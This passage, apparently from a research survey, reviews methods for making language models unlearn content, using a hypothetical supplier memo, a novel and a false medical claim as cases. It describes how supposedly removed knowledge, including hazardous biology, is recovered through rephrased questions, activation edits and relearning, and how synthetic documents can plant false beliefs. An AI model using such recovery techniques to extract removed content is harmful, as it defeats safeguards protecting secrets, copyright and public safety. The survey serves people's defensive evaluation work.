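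Wang and colleagues' experiments are the closest evidence on mismatched wording, but they tested the reverse case, in which the models had learned from original texts and the researchers altered only the forget set. They hid 30% of the tokens, had the model being unlearned rewrite each text, or added a watermark while rewriting. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr scored between 31.3% and 33.8% on hazardous biology with the altered texts, and 32.3% with clean ones. The questions the models got wrong also overlapped by more than 93%. Forgetting was noticeably weaker when the researchers hid more than 30% of the tokens or made the watermark so strong that the text became clumsy.

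Their explanation is that forgetting depends on a small number of important terms, and that rewriting kept 94.5% of these in their published example. Using only those terms as the forget set worked about as well as using the full text. If this explanation is right, the memo might work reasonably well as a forget set for a model trained on close paraphrases, which would also mention the K4, the seal and June. It may work less well for a model trained on essays like EntiGraph's, which can develop connections the source never states.

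A second experiment, which used NPO on the Harry Potter books, had less reassuring results. Unlearning with either the original or the rewritten forget set almost eliminated verbatim recall and correct answers about the books. But the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the original set and to 50.7 with the rewritten set. A membership test could also still identify the books as training data. A score of zero on this test would match a model that never trained on them. The model scored −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 after unlearning with the originals and −53.4 after unlearning with the rewrites. The rewrites therefore barely changed the score, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as strong suppression of the leak.

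### Generating a forget set

If any single version of a text makes a poor forget set, an operator can generate many versions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, generated a forget set from only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into ten parts and listed twenty points about each part for readers at each of four education levels, from primary school to doctoral. It then wrote five textbook chapters on each point, 4,000 in all, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

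They compared these sets with others on two models, using three unlearning methods. The table shows the percentage of questions that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered correctly after RMU. The biosecurity and Harry Potter questions have four options each.

| Subject to forget | Forget set | Subject | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 71.0 | 75.3 | 63.8 |
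| Biosecurity | Papers chosen by experts | 27.8 | 66.4 | 59.7 |
| Biosecurity | Generated textbook | 49.2 | 75.6 | 59.7 |
| Harry Potter | None | 75.6 | 75.3 | 63.8 |
| Harry Potter | Excerpts from the novels | 36.8 | 20.6 | 50.0 |
| Harry Potter | Generated textbook | 26.2 | 73.3 | 61.1 |

Unlearning with the generated textbook removed more knowledge of Harry Potter than unlearning with the novels, and did far less damage to the model's other abilities. One plausible reason is that much of a novel is ordinary English, so training a model to lose it harms those other abilities too. The textbook contains much more information about the story for its length.

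On biosecurity, the generated set did much worse than the experts' papers with this model, although the two tied at 30.9% on a model from Mistral. The experts' set had an advantage because it included papers that the test questions were based on. A set made by simply asking GPT-4o-mini for key facts about biosecurity had no effect on the Llama model. Variety seems to have helped for biosecurity and Harry Potter, where leaving out the intermediate steps made the text more repetitive and the results worse, but it made little difference for cybersecurity.

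Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, define the ideal forget set as the training texts plus every other text with the same meaning. Their method, BiForget, generates these variants with the same model that will undergo unlearning, because that model's output should reflect what it has learned. BiForget covers a whole subject by generating text until new samples add little variety, and covers single facts by rephrasing each statement.

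BiForget's rephrasings raised the forgetting score of all five methods tested on the invented authors, with 1% to forget. The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.05 counts as a pass. NPO rose from 0.27 to 0.33, RMU from 0.77 to 0.79, and OBLIVIATE, a newer method, from 0.08 to 0.92. BiForget worked less well on cybersecurity, which the researchers attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that subject. It could also work less well on a rarely mentioned valve, though someone who has the memo can give the model the facts to rephrase.

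Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues worked with books and scientific knowledge that models had learned from ordinary training text. They generated only the forget sets, so neither group tested content that had entered a model through synthetic data. The experiment with invented authors comes closer, because its models learned from text written by GPT-4, but its forget set is either that same text or a rephrasing of it. Orrin has the original but cannot access the generated training documents, so the case for any particular forget set in that situation rests on analogy.

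### Facts that should stay

Suppose a trade magazine reports in May that the K4 will be discontinued on 30 June, without giving a reason, and the model was also trained on that article. A model retrained without the memo and its rewrites could still give the date, but not the fact that the seal cracks below −10 °C. Successful unlearning should therefore remove the temperature and keep the date, even though the memo contains both. The same issue arises with copyright, since a newspaper may own its account of an earthquake but not the fact that it happened.

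*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning can make this distinction. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and wrote them up in five documents with different styles, including an interview, a career timeline and a list. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document had another twelve that appeared nowhere else. The researchers finetuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on all five documents, then tried to remove one. They stopped each method once the model's score on facts found only in the other four documents fell below 70, so that the methods had done roughly similar damage. The table shows how closely answers matched the correct ones, out of 100.

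| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
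| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

None of the nine methods tested came close to matching the retrained model. Most of them stopped the model from reciting the removed document, but it could still answer many questions about the twelve professors who appeared only in that document. It also lost between a quarter and two thirds of its score on facts that four other documents supported. RMU, which was very effective on hazardous biology, removed the least of the targeted knowledge here. Scores on six general tests fell only slightly, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed most of the damage.

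Damage to neighbouring knowledge also appears in real subjects, and its extent depends heavily on the method. When Zhu and colleagues used a method called representation rerouting to remove cybersecurity from the Mistral model, its average score on general tests barely changed, but its score on ordinary computer security questions fell from 66.0% to 33.7%. RMU, using the same generated texts, left that score at 64.7%.

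It is hard to say where a work's text ends, as songs show. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a file of computer code and in a restaurant review. Conversely, a recent song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910. The researchers tried to stop six models from reciting 50 works, mostly songs, while preserving the models' recall of other works.

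With a variant of NPO, forget sets found by searching large text collections reduced the number of passages the model could recite by about 21% for the 50 works requested for removal and by 23 to 26% for other works. Using the exact test passages as the forget set reduced it by 99.4% for the requested works and 86.3% for the others. UNDIAL, a different unlearning method, strongly suppressed the requested works even with the search-based sets. No combination of method and forget set that strongly suppressed the requested works spared the others. The searches relied on shared wording, so they would miss most of the relevant text if the source had been rewritten.

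### The state of the methods in 2026

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers research up to late August 2026 and does not name a best method. Rankings depend on how the tests score methods. In one matched comparison, RMU made the model forget more than a simpler version of NPO did, but it also reduced the model's usefulness more, so the simpler NPO did better overall. Another method moved ahead only when the comparison left out privacy.

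Results for the same method can differ just as much between laboratories. Wang and colleagues' NPO model kept 57.2 points of useful knowledge on the Harry Potter benchmark. On the same benchmark, the best NPO result that Xu and colleagues reported for BiForget was 20.8, while a retrained model scored 74.5. The two teams used different retain terms and probably different settings.

Newer methods try to limit what unlearning changes in the model. ReGLU makes the change through a small LoRA-style update and steers that update away from the directions the model uses for retained text. On Zephyr, it lowered the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival method, and kept at least 95% of the model's general knowledge score. PISCES uses a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, then edits the weights connected with an unwanted concept.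 According to the survey, it spares related knowledge better than the methods it was compared with, but it can remove only what the tool has isolated. That probably includes a famous fictional wizard but probably not one manufacturer's valve.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where nobody can list the content to remove. The method looks for statements by the model that a trusted reference collection doesn't support, traces them to particular neurons and trains small gates to reduce those neurons' activity. When the model had to forget 5% of the invented authors, the method scored 0.61 for usefulness and 0.83 for forgetting, compared with 0.55 and 0.69 for NPO with a retain term. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored zero for usefulness.

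This approach suits planted falsehoods better than true secrets. If a rival had forged the K4 memo, the claim about the seal would conflict with reliable sources, and the method might flag it. But if the memo is genuine, the method cannot distinguish a secret from any other fact that the reference collection lacks. The researchers acknowledge that removing accurate content requires a policy, or a record of where the content came from.

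Few of these experiments cover repeated removal requests. Orrin might report a second memo in the autumn, and then a novelist and a hospital might make requests too. Each round of unlearning changes weights that earlier rounds had already changed, so the damage can accumulate. According to the survey, later updates may also bring back content that an earlier one removed.

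## Checking that content is gone, and other ways to remove it

Suppose the supplier reports that it has made the model unlearn the K4 memo, and the model now answers "I don't know" when asked about the valve's future. That answer alone can't show whether the date is gone from the weights or the model is only less likely to state it.

A model that behaves almost exactly like one retrained without certain content may still hold that content, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained to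 copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. Let $Y$ be the withdrawal date that Orrin happened to choose, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The date is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

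where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone who could analyse every weight would then learn nothing about which date Orrin had picked. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so auditors use indirect tests.

### Questions and probes

The easiest test is to ask the model again in other words, in another language or through a task that depends on the content, such as planning a distributor's stock for the autumn. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions recovered facts about Harry Potter that a model had supposedly unlearned. A correct answer that nobody could have guessed shows that the content is still there, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it is gone.

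A probe of a model's activations can find information that the model doesn't output, but a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, which scrambles activations, although carefully written prompts can still get those models to produce the information they supposedly lost. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues altered an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

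### Relearning from other facts

Deeb and Roger's test retrains an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and checks whether the others come back. The facts must be independent, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. If retraining on most of the years restores correct answers about the others, those answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

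They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining: the years, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge with overlapping questions removed. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, and kept only results where accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate is

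$$\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after the same retraining}}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge retraining recovered, because guessing alone gives 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8% after retraining, which is about 79% of the original's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge had still survived. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back many of the years.

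The results were different for facts added by finetuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but after the other two methods it was below 35%, little better than guessing. A memo that a supplier added to a finished model may therefore be easier to remove than one from pretraining. But the experiment used only one dataset of bare facts, and a fact learned from hundreds of varied documents may be harder to remove.

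The test can also miss content that is still there, for example if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model. It needs many facts, and Orrin's memo contains only a few. If the supplier had removed several hundred memos at once, an auditor could retrain the model on most of the withdrawal dates and test it on the rest, provided the dates followed no pattern.

Relearning can also happen by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that finetuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A distributor that finetuned the cleaned model on its customer emails might bring back the K4's end date without having seen the memo.

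### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly judge unlearning methods on four benchmarks. TOFU, the set of 200 invented authors, compares an unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never trained on the authors chosen for removal. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and its six criteria include verbatim recall, factual knowledge and what a membership test can still detect. Both add the content by finetuning, so it is practical to train a clean model for comparison. But the birth-year experiment suggests that content added this way can be unusually easy to remove. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoid both benchmarks in *RepSelect* for this reason, and point out that neither includes a relearning test.

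WMDP and RWKU test knowledge from pretraining. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about subjects such as hazardous biology and cyberattacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a model that knows nothing about the subject could score well above the 25% expected from guessing. A score of 25% after unlearning may therefore mean that the method has disrupted the model's ability to answer such questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they scored each answer separately so the model could not compare them.

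RWKU's questions are about real, famous people, which makes the benchmark closer to a privacy request. But facts about a celebrity appear in many documents, so the results may not apply to a patient who appears in one hospital record.

### Unlearning designed to resist relearning

Since 2025, several methods have aimed specifically to prevent relearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one that searches for the small weight change that would most restore the content, then trains the model so that the content stays unlearned even after that change. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this method's protection weakened considerably as relearning continued.

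Sondej and colleagues think most unlearning is fragile because it mainly changes patterns that hazardous and harmless texts share. In a model's activations on hazardous biology texts, the strongest patterns correspond to common words and general terms such as "virus" and "RNA". Standard unlearning concentrates its changes on these patterns, which also damages the model's handling of ordinary text. Later retraining concentrates on the same patterns, so it can easily reverse the changes.

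Their method, RepSelect, weakens the part of each update that lies along the strongest patterns. A pattern twenty times as strong as the weakest one in the group keeps a twentieth of its share. The remaining update falls mostly on patterns specific to the unwanted content. The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets and measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers stayed below its original level after relearning. The reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five standard methods. For hazardous biology in a Llama model, the average probability of a correct token was 0.017 after unlearning and rose to no more than 0.033 during ten passes of relearning.

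Those ratios are partly due to a strict limit on the comparison. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, NPO and RMU barely reduced the Llama model's knowledge of biology even before relearning. RepSelect was less effective against bad habits than against facts. After relearning, the probability of harmful responses about animal abuse was only 13% below the original model's. Still, these results are the best evidence so far that unlearning applied to a finished model can survive relearning.

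### Filtering the data and training again

The most dependable way to remove content is to train a new model without it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded the documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the pretraining set. A less strict version used a classifier to readmit some flagged documents in the last stage of training.

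The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored roughly at chance on hazardous biology when each answer was scored separately. They resisted relearning through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that other safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless finetuning did not restore the knowledge either.

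Nearly all the computing went into training, and filtering took less than 1%. Training one of these models takes about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations, counting six per parameter per token. That is roughly 170 times as many as in Han and colleagues' largest experiment in teaching a model new documents, and commercial models are much larger.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. This is a serious gap for weapons instructions but not for a secret, since anyone who can paste Orrin's memo into a prompt already knows the secret. Rewritten text is a bigger problem for Orrin, because a filter that matches the memo's sentences would miss nearly all the documents generated from it. A filter that searches for "K4" would catch most of them.

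### Confining content to weights that can be deleted

A developer can also plan for removal by controlling which weights learn from which documents, an approach that *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for a chosen subject. Documents labelled as being on that subject update only the reserved weights. For some of the other documents, the researchers switch those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

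Labelling mistakes affect this approach less than they affect filtering. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them too.

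Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model took 350 steps to relearn it, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU took 50. The method needed about 5 to 6% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each restricted subject its own removable module and tested models with up to five billion parameters. The results stayed close to those of filtering. With half the labels missing, a model with its modules removed predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The researchers don't know how well the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

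For a novel, the developer needs to confine the wording. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that switching off selected neurons could remove memorised strings of random tokens fairly cleanly, but that removing memorised stories did more damage. They argue that a model stores natural text partly in the weights it uses for language in general. Their method gives each repeated document its own set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that document. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching these neurons off closed over half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories without reducing general performance, so some memorised wording could remain. The developer also has to recognise each document when it recurs, so the method would miss rewritten versions unless their source had been recorded.

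None of this helps a novelist who complains about an existing model, because the developer has to set up the separation before training.

### Detachable adapters

A company that adds its own documents to a finished model can take the simpler option of keeping them in a LoRA adapter. Roland and colleagues also tested this, by training a base model on general text and then a separate adapter for each restricted subject. With complete labels, the results were close to those of filtering at every model size from 50 million to five billion parameters. If the memo was only ever in an adapter, the company can remove it by detaching the adapter, and doesn't need a relearning test to confirm that it is gone.

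The drawback is that an operator can remove only a whole adapter. If one adapter held all of Orrin's memos, withdrawing a single memo would mean deleting the adapter or training it again. Using a separate adapter for each memo would avoid that, but Roland and colleagues found that performance generally fell when they switched on several adapters at once.

Removing the adapter also leaves copies elsewhere. Xu and colleagues warn that content can survive in search databases, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, which a test of the model alone does not check. If the supplier keeps the documents it generated from the memo and uses them to train its next model, that model will learn the secret too.

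### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests using unlearning as the first of two steps. The developer first makes the model stop showing the unwanted knowledge, then trains a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the model's outputs on ordinary text. Knowledge that remains in the old model but no longer affects those outputs isn't passed on. In tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, some of the new networks resisted relearning almost as well as models trained on filtered data. The result depends on the first step, because the new network also learns any unwanted content left in the outputs.

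To save computing, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to discard. The model is then repaired by training it to copy the undamaged version. A larger $\alpha$ gives better protection but requires more repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as filtering did, using 60 to 80% of the computing needed to retrain and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

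It worked less well on hazardous knowledge in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Relearning became slower, but general knowledge scores fell by nearly 5% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair training. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and unlearning beforehand would add little to their costs.

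### Overwriting and blocking

The evidence that training a model on plausible falsehoods removes dangerous knowledge is poor, even though synthetic document finetuning can make a model act on a false claim. Deeb and Roger's retraining reversed the effect of training on wrong answers, among other methods. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of papers on hazardous biology and added them to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better. They had also altered each paper separately, so the falsehoods weren't consistent with one another, unlike those used in synthetic document finetuning.

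Output filters check a model's answers and block those that contain unwanted content, but they leave the weights unchanged. A company can install a filter quickly and correct the filter's mistakes without retraining the model, which makes filters useful while a slower remedy is under way. They offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

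### What counts as removal for a memo, a novel and a false claim

The table compares how these approaches would suit three kinds of content.

| Approach | Company memo | Novel | False medical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and retrain | Must catch rewritten versions too | Quotations on other websites may remain | Must spare accurate text on the same subject |
| Deletable weights | Needs labels before training | Suits text that recurs word for word | Someone must have spotted the claim before training |
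| Detachable adapter | Best choice if the memo was added to a finished model | Little help if the book was in the pretraining data | Also removes accurate material in the same adapter |
| Unlearn and distil | Very expensive for one document | Could cover many books at once | Removes the claim without supplying the truth |
| Overwrite with falsehoods | Gives users a wrong date | Little use against memorised wording | Replaces one error with another |
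| Output filter | Can miss indirect questions | Can block recitation but not paraphrase | Can miss advice that relies on the claim |

A single correct answer about the memo to one distributor would be enough to cause harm, so Orrin should want the strictest proof that the memo is gone. The best proof is a record showing that the memo was only ever in an adapter and that the supplier has deleted both the adapter and the generated documents. Without that record, Orrin would need to ask the model indirect questions and run a relearning test, and some doubt would remain even if neither recovered the memo.

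A novelist needs to know whether anyone can still extract her wording, and it is acceptable if the model can still describe the plot. An auditor with the weights can calculate the probability that the model produces each passage, given both short and long prompts. The auditor can then finetune the model on other novels and repeat the check, because this can revive memorised text that the first check missed. The auditor could also adapt Deeb and Roger's test by retraining the model on some chapters and checking whether it can recite the others, since the exact wording of one chapter is little help in reciting another.

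The test for a false medical claim should be whether the model's advice depends on it. Erasing the claim may not be the best remedy, because patients will still read it online and ask about it. A model trained without the claim might accept it from the prompt, while a model trained on the claim and why it is wrong can correct the patient. The second model would fail a test for complete removal, so the auditor should instead ask for treatment plans that would change if the claim were true, and check that the model keeps to the correct answer when a user argues.

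There is less evidence on how to make such a correction last. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, the model that seldom repeated the arson story was trained on corrected posts instead of the false ones, so its result doesn't show whether corrections work after a model has trained on the false posts. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that varied documents explaining the truth would work better than a short list of corrections.
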